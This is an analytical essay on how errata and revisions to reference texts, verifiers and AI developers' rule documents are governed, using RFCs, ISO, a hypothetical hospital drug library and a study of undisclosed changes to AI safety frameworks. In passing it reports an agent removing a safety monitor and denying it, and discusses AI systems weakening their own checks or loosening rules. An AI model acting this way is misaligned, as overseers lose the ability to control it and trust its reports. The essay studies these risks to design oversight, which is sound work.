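A verified erratum helps only the people who see it. The RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* explains that errata appear in a sidebar on each RFC's web page, but not in the plain-text, PDF or XML files. A web view also shows verified errata within the text. An engineer or AI coding assistant that retrieves the plain-text file gets the original errors without warning. If the file is missing a "not", the assistant will write code that does the opposite of what was intended, and a verifier that relies on the same file will accept the code.

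Jay Daley, the IETF's executive director, considered uncorrected errors the most serious problem with unchangeable RFCs. In *Limited Mutability for RFCs* (2023), he counted 2,944 verified errata, some of which corrected errors that inverted the intended meaning. He suggested allowing new versions of an RFC, but only to correct "original errors" or to maintain its formatting and similar features. An original error is one that the authors would have corrected had they found it before publication.

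Daley divided original errors by their effect on readers. Editorial errors don't affect the technical meaning. *Transparent* errors are technical, but readers will probably understand the intended meaning. *Misleading* errors leave readers with the wrong meaning or unsure of the right one. Normally only a misleading error would justify a new version. This ranking seems sensible for human readers but works less well for software. A pharmacist will understand "take two tablets dialy", but an exact-match program may fail to recognise the last word and skip the instruction.

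*Something Better Than Errata* (Farrell, 2024) called the current system "basically a mess" and proposed replacing it. Each RFC's web page would have a button for comments, and readers could vote on those that reported errors, with votes from authors and other experts counting more. Popular reports would go to the people with authority to approve them, who could approve a correction only if software could apply it automatically. The usual web view would then show the RFC with its errata applied and let readers see what had changed. An area director could reverse a mistaken approval. Farrell wanted to limit the system to errors and leave revisions to new RFCs.

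The managers responsible for the different kinds of RFC discussed these ideas in Dublin in late 2024 and opposed a separate forum. Jean Mahoney reported to the working group on RFC policy that they worried the forum would lose touch with the working groups and that a few people with plenty of time, but not necessarily the right knowledge, would dominate it. They wanted any discussion of errata to stay on the relevant working group's mailing list, where one exists. That keeps decisions with the people who wrote the text, but it helps little with an RFC whose working group closed years ago.

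Neither proposal had been adopted by the second half of 2026. Farrell's draft expired in June 2025, and a June 2026 list of the policy group's drafts, *RFC Series Working Group (rswg) Internet Drafts*, includes none on errata. The IETF launched a new errata website in May 2026, but its *A new suite of modern tools coming for editing and publishing RFCs* (2026) describes the site as "substantively the same as the existing system", with better screening of reports and a new login.

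The tradition that RFCs never change has partly ended. Since January 2025, *RFC Formats and Versions* (Hoffman and Flanagan) has allowed the Production Center to reissue an RFC as long as it preserves the meaning as far as possible. The Center must archive the old files and publish a reason for each change. Hoffman and Rossi (2026) kept this rule in *RFC Editor Model (Version 3)*. A typical use is to fix how a page looks. In *RFC Production Center Report*, Jean Mahoney (2026) described a plan to change the font links in existing web pages because Chrome no longer displayed bold text properly. Restoring a missing "not" would change the meaning, so that correction still has to be made in a separate erratum.

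A hospital can avoid this problem fairly easily because it controls the text its assistant reads. It should make each verified correction in the library itself and save the old version, with its dates, for any later investigation.

### Three other designs

WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard for web pages, handles corrections and revisions the same way. Its *living standard* has no numbered editions, and editors change the text whenever a correction or new feature is ready. A change to what browsers must do normally needs tests and the support of at least two browser makers. Readers always see the latest text, so they don't have to look for errata. WHATWG also keeps a permanent snapshot of the text after each edit, for anyone who needs to know what the standard required on a given day. Continuous editing suits browsers, which update themselves every few weeks, but a hospital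 that adopted each edit automatically would risk adopting bad revisions.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) separates corrections from changes in content. A *corrigendum* corrects an error or ambiguity that was introduced during drafting or publication and could lead to incorrect or unsafe use. ISO's directives forbid using one to update outdated information, a rule very close to the first part of the IETF's test. ISO can also issue a corrected version of the whole document. An *amendment* changes or adds to the technical content, and ISO's member national standards bodies vote on it. These bodies also review every standard at least once every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO allows at most two separate corrigenda or amendments to a standard before it has to publish a new edition, so readers don't have to piece together the current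 rules from a long series of documents.

The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises its standards every three to five years, which is too slow if a rule about sprinklers turns out to be dangerous. Between editions, it can issue a *tentative interim amendment*, which, unlike an erratum, can address a hazard that nobody knew about when the standard appeared. The public can comment on the proposal, and the technical committee votes separately on whether the change is technically sound and whether it is urgent. Each vote needs a three-quarters majority, and a separate council makes the final decision. The amendment is tentative because it hasn't gone through the full process, so the committee has to consider it again for the next edition.

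### Sorting requests for a hospital's library

Suppose the hospital receives four requests to change its library. The first is to correct a misplaced decimal point, because the committee approved 0.5 mg but the library lists 5 mg. The second is to fix a rule that somebody miscopied from a guideline, which makes the assistant reduce the dose when kidney function is above 30 instead of below it. The third is based on the new trial, in which one tablet of drug D works as well as two. The fourth is based on a new law that has cut the longest permitted prescription from 30 days to 14.

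| Request | Was the entry wrong when published? | Does the change keep what the committee approved? | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misplaced decimal** | Yes | Yes | Erratum |
| **Miscopied rule** | Yes | Yes | Erratum |
| **New trial** | No | No | Revision |
| **Changed law** | No | No | Revision |

A reviewer can settle the first two by checking the text against its source, which is the committee's minutes for the decimal and the edition of the guideline that the hospital approved for the kidney rule. If the publisher has since raised the threshold from 30 to 45, the erratum should restore "below 30", and changing it to 45 needs a revision. Otherwise someone could introduce a new medical rule while claiming to fix a copying error.

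The new trial fails both parts of the test, because two tablets was right on the evidence available and the committee meant to recommend it. The case is harder if the trial had already appeared when the committee met but no member had read it. The entry was then arguably wrong on the day it was published, like the 7% of systematic reviews that were already out of date when they appeared. Daley's definition, read literally, would even allow a correction, since the committee would have chosen a different dose if it had known about the trial. But the committee did approve two tablets, and a single reviewer can't tell how it would have weighed the trial against other evidence. Under the IETF's test, the change would have to wait for a revision, which seems right.

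A revision to reflect a changed law can be urgent even if it needs no medical judgement. A revision applies from a certain date, so the 30-day prescriptions that the assistant issued before the new law took effect were legal. An erratum means that the entry was wrong from the start, so after correcting the decimal, the hospital also has to find every patient who received ten times the intended dose.

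Most changes a medical library needs are revisions. New evidence could make nearly a fifth of its entries outdated within three years, and the errata procedure could correct none of them. Answer keys for AI tests are different. Many of the faults in Humanity's Last Exam were there when it was published, and correcting them doesn't depend on new discoveries.

If the hospital had only an errata procedure, staff would be tempted to pass off a change based on new evidence as a correction, because the assistant would otherwise keep recommending the old dose. The hospital therefore also needs a revision procedure, with a faster route for emergencies, as the NFPA has. A pharmacist should be able to suspend a dangerous entry immediately, but choosing a new dose is a medical decision that the original committee never made.

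## Who may revise the reference and the verifier

There are four powers over the library. Somebody has to *propose* each change, and somebody has to *approve* it, after which the assistant must follow it. The third power is a *veto*, which stops a change before it takes effect, or the closely related power to *suspend* an entry, which takes it out of use while others decide what to do about it. A pharmacist who may suspend an entry but may not choose the new dose holds this third power. Finally, somebody may hear *appeals* from people who think a decision was wrong.

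Some of these powers are more dangerous than others. A bad proposal wastes a reviewer's time, so a hospital can accept proposals from anyone, as the IETF does with error reports. Someone who abuses a veto can keep a wrong entry in use but cannot write a new one. An approver can expose every patient to a wrong dose. Appeals limit the damage only if people find out about the change.

### The text, the checker and the rules of change

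Suppose a department head wants the assistant to recommend three tablets of drug D, although the committee's limit is two. The obvious course is to ask the committee to raise the limit. The head could also have a programmer give the verifier a tolerance of one tablet, or persuade the management to let departments approve doses for their own patients, and then approve three tablets without the committee. Patients would get three tablets in all three cases, but the library would not show the programmer's change.

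The hospital therefore has to assign the four powers separately for the reference, for the verifier and for the rules on changing either. The verifier is the easiest to overlook because changing it looks like routine engineering. Yet whoever turns a written rule into code also interprets it, and Dantas and colleagues warn that a faulty translation gives false assurance because it runs without errors, so the committee has to approve the code as well as the written rule. An AI may even interfere with its own checks. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a case OpenAI disclosed in which an agent removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

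Rules about who may make changes lead to a regress, because if a charter determines who may edit the library, someone must be able to edit the charter, and any document governing that would need an editor too. Constitutions have the same problem. The US Constitution forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it does not expressly forbid amending that prohibition. Some lawyers therefore think two amendments could take away the equal vote, the first by repealing the prohibition and the second by changing the state's representation. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a clause cannot logically authorise its own replacement, though countries have changed their amendment clauses and continued to function.

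The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal authority ultimately rests on the social fact that officials in practice accept some rule as final. By the same reasoning, the chain of authority in a hospital ends with the board, which can switch the assistant off, and with the legislature and courts above it. At an AI developer, it ends with the people who control the training runs, regardless of the developer's charter.

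Hospitals can still make the two-step trick harder. A *protected core* is the part of a specification that an ordinary revision may not alter. It should include the rule that protects it. Otherwise, anyone with ordinary powers of revision can delete that rule and then delete the core. The hospital should also enforce the written rule with access controls. If one engineer's password is enough to change the verifier, that engineer can approve changes alone, whatever the written rule says.

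### Seven candidates

People who claim the right to decide usually appeal to knowledge, a legal mandate, the consent of those affected, or responsibility for harm.

A *developer* appeals mainly to responsibility. It built the system, it may have to pay for the harm, and only it can retrain the model. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic gives its own decision-making processes the final say on safety because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude. It disclaims any special wisdom. But a developer also sells the product that has to pass the check, and when the product keeps breaking a rule, relaxing the rule is often cheaper than retraining the product.

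An *expert body* is the most likely to know what is true about drug D. The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in 1997 that governments should hand more decisions to independent experts, as they already do with interest rates, because the questions are technical and politicians think short-term. But experts can mistake their own values for findings. Suppose a trial shows that two tablets cure more patients than one but also damage more kidneys. How many cures are worth one damaged kidney is a value judgement, and a panel of kidney specialists may make it differently from the patients.

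*Standards organisations* rely on limited consent, since engineers who dislike an IETF standard needn't use it. In 1992 David Clark, an early architect of the internet, described the IETF's approach as "rough consensus and running code" and rejected kings, presidents and voting. Peter Cihon argued for AI standards in 2019, partly because standards bodies can spread good practice across borders without a treaty. However, most of the people who give consent are paid by their employers to attend, and patients on drug D don't take part.

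A *government agency* has a legal mandate, and voters can remove the government that directs it. James Landis, a former chair of the US securities regulator, gave the classic defence of agencies in 1938, arguing that legislatures cannot foresee the details and courts have to wait for a lawsuit, so a specialised body must act in between. The chain of command that makes an agency accountable also lets a minister overrule its specialists, as happened with the CDC's page on autism.

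The argument for *courts* is that they are independent of whoever wrote the text. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that judges were the least dangerous branch because they control neither the army nor the budget, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court decided that judges, not agencies, should settle the meaning of unclear statutes. Courts are slow, and they see only the disputes that somebody brings. They are much better at judging whether a procedure was followed than what a dose should be. Judge Murphy, for instance, could rule on the vaccine committee's membership without working out a vaccine schedule himself.

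The *affected public* can claim a say because it bears the consequences. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl defended the principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried something similar in 2023, when they asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. But the participants were all American, while users live all over the world, and whoever sorts the proposals and writes the instructions has a lot of influence over the outcome. A vote also can't establish the right dose of drug D, although it could help decide how to weigh cures against kidney damage.

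*The AI itself* may know more than any of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2014 that people might specify a procedure by which a superintelligent AI works out the right values, since their own attempt to write them down would probably contain mistakes. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that although intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, it does not settle how to trade one value against another. It adds that if the only written rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would make every decision about what to refuse. GPT-6 Astra's corrections to the physics answer key are a good argument for letting an AI propose changes, but they don't justify letting it approve them, because an AI that approves changes to its own rules can pass any check by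 weakening it.

### Who may change the AI developers' rule documents

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave, and each rule in it has an authority level. Only OpenAI can override *root* rules, while an explicit instruction from a user can override *user-level* rules. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a way to help models use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Only OpenAI, therefore, can change the rules that determine how far developers and users may direct the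 model.

In March 2026 OpenAI described its procedure for revising its specification. Anyone at the company may comment or propose a change, and dozens of employees have contributed text. A broad group from different departments gives final approval. The public can take part through feedback forms, published criticism and occasional exercises to collect democratic input, and OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes. Constantin reports that OpenAI also asked people where they disagreed with the balance in the October version. In effect, outsiders can propose changes, but they have no vote or veto, and nobody independent hears appeals.

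OpenAI also controls the verifier, a published set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals that it uses to measure how well its models comply. If training teaches a model to break the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting either the model's behaviour or the Spec. The Spec is sometimes at fault, so changing it has to remain an option. But Lanotte's warning about learners that loosen their own rules applies equally to a company under pressure to meet a launch date.

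The Spec also contains "red-line principles", including a promise that OpenAI will never use hidden instructions to deliberately make the model less objective in products such as ChatGPT. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) detailed comparison of the old and new texts, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, these principles did not change in October. They are protected from users and other developers, but OpenAI could still rewrite them by its usual procedure.

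OpenAI argues that published rules restrain the people who write them, because any change has to be explicit. It has described some changes more explicitly than others. One entry in the October changelog reads "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle", so anybody can see that users can now override a rule that used to be at root level. Mowshowitz regretted the demotion, although it made no practical difference according to an AI model he consulted. For the August update, by contrast, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list several topics and then "a few other small changes and copy edits". OpenAI has also stopped writing a blog post for every update and expects readers to follow changes on the Spec's own site.

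Whoever classifies a change also chooses the procedure it must go through, so people should be able to appeal the classification as well as the change. OpenAI described much of what it deleted in October as style guidance, but the deletions included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a style. The same problem arises with errata, where a reporter can label a missing "not" as editorial.

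Anthropic similarly writes and revises its own constitution. It consulted outside specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology, as well as earlier Claude models. Consulting the models is unusual, and they can propose changes but not veto them. The constitution is harder to audit than the Spec because it emphasizes character, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. An outsider can more easily spot a rule dropping from root to user level than a rewording that lowers the standard of good character.

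Microsoft published its code of conduct as a draft in September 2026. According to THE Journal that month, the company had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Critics therefore have time to object to the text before any model is trained on it. As far as is publicly known, though, no outsider can block a change at any of the three companies.

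### Silent revision

People who can't block a change can still criticise it, complain to a regulator or stop using the product, provided they know about it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much AI developers tell them about changes to *safety frameworks*, which explain how a developer will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. These frameworks set rules for the company rather than the model, but the same companies also write and revise their models' conduct documents.

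Zhu collected every public version that could still be found of the frameworks of 12 developers. Seven had published at least two labelled versions, which gave 12 pairs of consecutive versions to compare in full. For each pair, Zhu classified every *commitment*, meaning any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or added. There were 710 commitments in all. A change counted as *material* if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what followed from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

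Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Four of the 12 pairs came from xAI, which published no such accounts. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account did | Changes | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced the change** | 140 | 36% | Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
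| **Named the topic only** | 134 | 34% | Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve |
| **Did not mention it** | 118 | 30% | OpenAI's commitment to keep enabling external research and government access became a discretionary clause |

Zhu's strict measure counts the last two rows as silent, and by that measure companies failed to clearly disclose 64% of material changes. The lenient measure counts only the last row as silent and gives 30%. The strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20% if the unit is a section of a document instead of a single commitment, and a section counts as announced when the company announced any change in it.

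Some of the silent changes were large. In its first framework, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment if its safety measures fell behind. In the second version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog. Google DeepMind once defined a level of AI-driven research progress with the example "2x", meaning twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It dropped the number in the next version, though in its announcement it described such definitions as "sharpened".

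The companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Including them lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but leaving out these mixed cases only lowers the 75% to 70%.

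Weakened commitments were also silent more often than strengthened ones, at 70% against 52% on the strict measure. Zhu considers two explanations. One is that changelog writers remember the themes they meant to change and miss the details, which would explain much of the silence but not why weakened commitments were silent more often. The other is that organisations describe what they add and don't mention what they loosen. The evidence for the second is fairly thin. On the lenient measure the difference nearly disappears (33% against 30%), so companies mentioned weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but more vaguely. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid anything on purpose.

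Zhu found that an account's completeness was only weakly related to its length and more strongly related to the number of separate items it listed, though eight pairs are too few to be sure of either. The best format was a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. For one revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history together did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but did not publish one for its largest, which had 86 material changes.

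Companies had also replaced nine files under the same address or version label without adding a new identifier, and two of the replacements contained material changes. A hospital that identifies a document only as "version 2" could therefore end up with a different text. It should save the file and its *hash*, a short code that is computed from the file's contents and changes when they change.

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu checked the coding by hand. A Claude model first coded all 710 rows. Zhu, who had written the codebook and had a hypothesis to test, reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Claude models then did three repeat runs and a blind recoding of disputed rows, which led to further corrections. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60,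 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. All the Claude models come from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Anthropic's rates are unremarkable, but using a model from another company would have been an easy extra check.

The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, even though most disagreements were about whether a text announced a change or only named its topic. The two other models would have put the rate three to six points lower on the sample. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. It is safer to say that roughly half to two-thirds of changes were not clearly disclosed than to cite either exact figure. Nobody has measured other industries in the same way, so it's unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

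### What the law requires when a framework changes

Zhu describes two sets of rules that already cover these revisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the text changed.

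A company can satisfy both without listing what it changed. "We made our safeguards less prescriptive to reflect current practice" is a justification, and arguably a changelog entry, but a reader still has to compare two long documents to find the affected commitments. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the California act took effect and 67% for the five after it. These are too few revisions to tell much about the law's effect, but there is certainly no sign of improvement.

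Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work, since whoever edits a document can produce a redline in minutes. Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the requirement automatically, which seems too generous. The redline in the study did not show whether two of the five changes made the commitment stronger or weaker, and a company could bury one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. A short table with the old text, the new text and the direction of each change would be better, with the redline attached as proof. A company also has to keep its old versions online. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic withdrew the first three, so nobody outside the company can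 check the changelog.

Such a duty would not change who has the power to approve revisions, but it would make the other powers usable, because a regulator, journalist or customer could challenge a particular change within days. It would also help auditors. An auditor who tests a company against its current text without knowing what the previous one promised accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

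### Can the approver be out of the proposer's reach?

Many people would go further and require an approver whom the proposed change cannot alter or replace. An approval is evidence of a change's merit only if the approver could have refused. A change that produces its own approval would pass regardless of its merit.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of this for AI systems that help to improve themselves. It separates generating possible updates, selecting one with an evaluator, and committing it to the system. If someone revises the evaluator using the outputs it selected, its blind spots can grow from one round to the next. Suppose the hospital retrains its AI verifier every month on the answers it accepted. If the verifier tends to overlook missing kidney warnings, many of the accepted answers will lack one, and the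 next verifier will learn to treat the warning as optional. After a year it may accept almost anything about kidneys, even though nobody proposed dropping the warning.

Human approvers have a similar weakness, but someone can replace them before proposing a change. Kennedy had replaced the vaccine committee before it voted to weaken recommendations, and none of those votes altered its membership. A useful rule therefore has to stop people from replacing approvers to get a particular result, for example by giving members fixed terms that end in different years.

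Taken literally, though, the principle can't hold everywhere, because whoever has final authority has nobody above them to approve changes to their own powers. Legislatures handle this partly by delaying when changes take effect. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change to the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election of representatives, so members who vote for a rise may no longer be in office to receive it. The hospital's committee could likewise vote on its own rules if the new ones applied only after the current members' terms.

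An approver the proposer can't influence can still be wrong. Gong and colleagues point out that a biased evaluator can distort the selection even if it never changes. A committee that nobody can replace might defend an outdated dose for decades. Someone other than the proposer must be able to replace the approver, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the pending decision.

Requiring a second, independent approver blocks some good changes. Suppose the hospital receives 100 proposals, 90 of them good, and two approvers judge them independently, each accepting 80% of the good changes and 17% of the bad ones, as the DeepFact experts did.

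| | Good changes adopted (of 90) | Bad changes adopted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **One approver** | 72 | 1.7 |
| **Two approvers, both must agree** | 58 | 0.3 |

The second approver stops about 1.4 bad changes and 14 good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad change does roughly ten times as much harm as missing a good one. Real approvers share training and sources, so a second one would stop fewer bad changes than this. One competent committee is probably enough for a routine dose update. A change to the verifier or to the hospital's values can affect every answer at once, so it is quite plausible that a bad one would do ten times as much harm as missing a good one.

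So the principle still holds in a narrower form. Nobody should approve a change that affects their own position or makes it easier for their own work to pass, and the largest changes need a second approver whom the proposer doesn't appoint. The AI developers' procedures don't meet this standard, because employees approve the rules that their own company's models must pass, and the company can replace those employees. A full outside veto might be hard to justify, because outsiders don't bear the consequences of blocking a good change. A power to delay changes would be easier to defend. Britain's House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently. An outside panel could have the power to delay a change to a developer's root rules by, say, 90 days and to make the company publish its reasons.

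### When there is no time to ask

A pharmacist who can suspend an entry can protect patients while its revision awaits independent approval. This addresses the usual objection to such approval, that patients can't wait for it. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose of drug D to 40 patients a day and the revision takes 29 days, the average for NICE's COVID-19 revisions, 1,160 patients receive that dose. Suspending the entry within a day reduces this to 40.

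That is a strong argument for emergency powers, but they should expire. For example, when workers face grave danger, the US workplace safety agency can issue a temporary standard without the usual public comments, but it is supposed to replace that standard with an ordinary one within six months. People can still challenge the temporary standard in court, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a rule on COVID-19 vaccination and testing that the agency had issued this way.

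An expiry date is a weak limit on a power if the person who holds the power can also renew it. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have generally done so. The one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. South Africa's constitution is stricter, because a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%.

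The hospital could adopt a similar rule. Any pharmacist may suspend an entry for 14 days. If patients can't do without the drug, a named senior doctor may also set a temporary dose for the same period. Only the committee can extend either measure, and a second extension needs a larger majority. The hospital must also decide what happens if the committee does nothing. Restoring the old entry automatically would be reckless, because a pharmacist thought it was dangerous and nobody has checked whether it is. Leaving the temporary dose in place would let one doctor change the reference permanently. The best default is for the assistant to give no answer and refer patients to a pharmacist, and the extra work would push the committee to act.

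A suspension can also do harm, because patients may miss a drug or vaccine they need, so people should be able to appeal against it within a day or two. Emergency powers over the verifier should be even narrower. An engineer who finds a fault at night may go back to the last approved version or make the verifier send every case to a human, but may not write a new check, because declaring an emergency would then be the quickest way to loosen a check.

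### Assigning the powers

The assignments below suit the hospital. For a developer's conduct document, an outside panel that can delay changes could replace the patients' council, and the company's board could replace the hospital's board. A *change of values* is one that no trial could settle, such as a change in how much kidney damage to accept to cure one more patient. A change with both medical and moral parts should follow the stricter row.

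| Kind of change | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can veto or suspend | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | Anyone, including the AI | One pharmacist who did not write the entry, after checking its source | Any pharmacist can suspend the entry | The expert committee |
| **New evidence** | Anyone, including the AI | The expert committee | Any pharmacist can suspend the entry for 14 days | Clinicians from another hospital |
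| **Change of values** | Staff, patients or the committee | The hospital's board, after a public consultation | A patients' council can delay the change by 90 days | A regulator or court |
| **Change to the verifier** | Engineers or the committee; the AI may only report faults | The committee and a tester from outside the engineering team, who must both agree | The engineer on duty can restore the last approved version | The board, advised by an outside auditor |

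## Testing a revision before it takes effect

Approvers can study a proposed rule carefully and still not know how it will work on real patients. They could find out by testing it on new cases while the old rule stays in force. Lanotte, a computer scientist at the University of Insubria in Italy, has worked out how to do this when an AI writes the revisions and nobody can assume the AI is competent or honest.

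The method applies to rules that require a response within a set time after a certain event, in at least a set share of cases. Suppose the hospital requires staff to test a patient's kidneys within three days after the patient starts drug D, in at least 90% of cases. The hospital then moves its laboratory to another site, results take longer, and violations rise. An AI proposes allowing five days.

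### From proposal to activation

A fixed program, which Lanotte calls the *governor*, decides whether the proposal takes effect. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the success rates in the two most recent blocks of completed cases. If the rate has dropped by more than a set margin, the AI may propose a revision.
2. It rejects any proposal that changes the protected core or exceeds limits that the designers set in advance.
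3. It applies one surviving proposal to new cases as they arrive, but only to collect evidence. The old rule stays in force.
4. It activates the new rule once the evidence is strong enough. The new rule then governs only the cases that begin afterwards.

The protected core specifies which cases the rule must always cover and which response it must always require. The hospital might specify that patients with kidney disease must always get the kidney test. A revision could add other patients or a second test, but it could not exempt patients with kidney disease or replace the kidney test with a blood-pressure reading. The limits might be a deadline of at most seven days and a required success rate of at least 90%.

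Lanotte advises designers to protect the situations that matter for safety rather than the typical ones, and to protect only the parts of the response that would be unsafe to omit. If the protected core contains too much, the governor has to reject every useful revision.

The new cases have to arrive after the governor selects the proposal. If an AI compares eight poor rules on last month's patients, the best of them may look good by luck, which doesn't carry over to patients who arrive later.

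The test measures whether the ward meets the new rule, not whether the rule is good for patients. The ward would meet a seven-day deadline more easily than a five-day one, and only the core and the limits stop an AI from loosening the rule until the ward complies. The people who set those limits therefore make the medical judgement.

The method also can't test every kind of change. The governor can check a five-day deadline alongside a three-day one because patients get the same care under both. But watching patients who take two tablets of drug D doesn't show how they would have done on one tablet. A new dose needs a clinical trial, or a gradual introduction with close review, as in Nolla's acne pilot.

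### Cases that begin under the old rule

Suppose a patient starts drug D on 1 March, the five-day rule takes effect on 3 March, and staff do the kidney test on 5 March. The test is late under the old rule but on time under the new one. Lanotte's method applies the version in force when each case began, so this test counts as late.

If the governor applied the new version to unfinished cases, an AI could avoid a violation by getting a looser rule activated just before the deadline. A stricter rule could make a test overdue even though staff had been on schedule. The same events would also count as a success or a failure depending on the activation date, so no one could measure each rule's success rate separately.

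This applies to the record, not to the patient's care. If the hospital learns that two tablets damage the kidneys, a patient halfway through a course should change dose immediately, even though the assistant followed the rule in force when it recommended two.

### A good average can hide the cases that matter most

Suppose 5% of the patients who start drug D have kidney disease. Under the proposed five-day rule, staff test 96% of the other patients on time but only 40% of those with kidney disease, perhaps because their samples go to a slower specialist laboratory.

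| | Patients | Tested on time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary cases** | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| **Protected cases** | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| **All cases** | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

The overall rate passes the 90% threshold, although 30 of the 50 patients who most need the test do not get it on time. The protected core is also intact, because the rule still requires a kidney test for these patients. Lanotte proposes to fix this by certifying separate rates for all cases and for the protected cases alone.

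An overall success rate hides failures most easily when they fall in a small group. In Lanotte's proof, protected cases make up 1% of all cases, and their success rate falls from 99% to zero while the overall rate stays at 99%. This can happen without bad faith, because an AI that is given only the overall rate will prefer whatever raises it. Gong and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI systems that update themselves, where a safety constraint weakens over successive updates while task performance improves, so they recommend evaluating safety and capability separately.

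The second rate protects only the group that somebody thought to name. If the new deadline also fails pregnant patients, who are not in the core, the governor will not detect the failure.

### How many cases the test needs

A success rate in a sample can be higher than the true rate by luck. Hoeffding's bound, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how likely this is. For *n* independent cases, the chance that the observed rate exceeds the true rate by at least ε is no more than

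e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance to 5% with a margin of 5 points, the hospital needs

n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 600

If 95% of 600 cases succeed, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%. To certify the protected rate this precisely, it needs 600 *protected* cases. If only one case in 20 is protected, it needs about 12,000 cases overall, which would take 300 days with 40 patients starting drug D each day.

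These figures assume that the hospital chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. Lanotte's governor checks after every case, which gives a bad rule many chances to pass by luck. To compensate, it divides the permitted 5% among all possible sample sizes, so a rule has to meet a much stricter standard at each check. A margin of 5 points then requires about 4,000 protected cases.

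| Test, at 95% confidence | Protected cases | All cases, if 5% are protected | Time at 40 patients a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact binomial test, one look, no failures, 10-point margin** | 29 | 580 | 15 days |
| **Hoeffding, one look, 10-point margin** | 150 | 3,000 | 75 days |
| **Hoeffding, one look, 5-point margin** | 600 | 12,000 | 300 days |
| **Lanotte's bound, checked after every case, 5-point margin** | 4,000 | 80,000 | 5.5 years |

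Five and a half years is too long, because more than a fifth of the library would be outdated by then if it aged at the rate of the Spanish recommendations. The exact test is much quicker, but it assumes that cases are independent and that the success rate never changes. Lanotte's bound needs neither assumption, which matters on a ward where one staff shortage can delay many tests. A hospital could save time by pooling protected cases with other hospitals, or by accepting a wider margin, since doubling the margin cuts the number of cases to about a quarter.

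In an even more demanding example from Lanotte, protected cases are 1% of the total and every one succeeds. Certifying a 90% success rate then takes 928 protected cases, or about 92,800 cases overall.

### An error budget for repeated revisions

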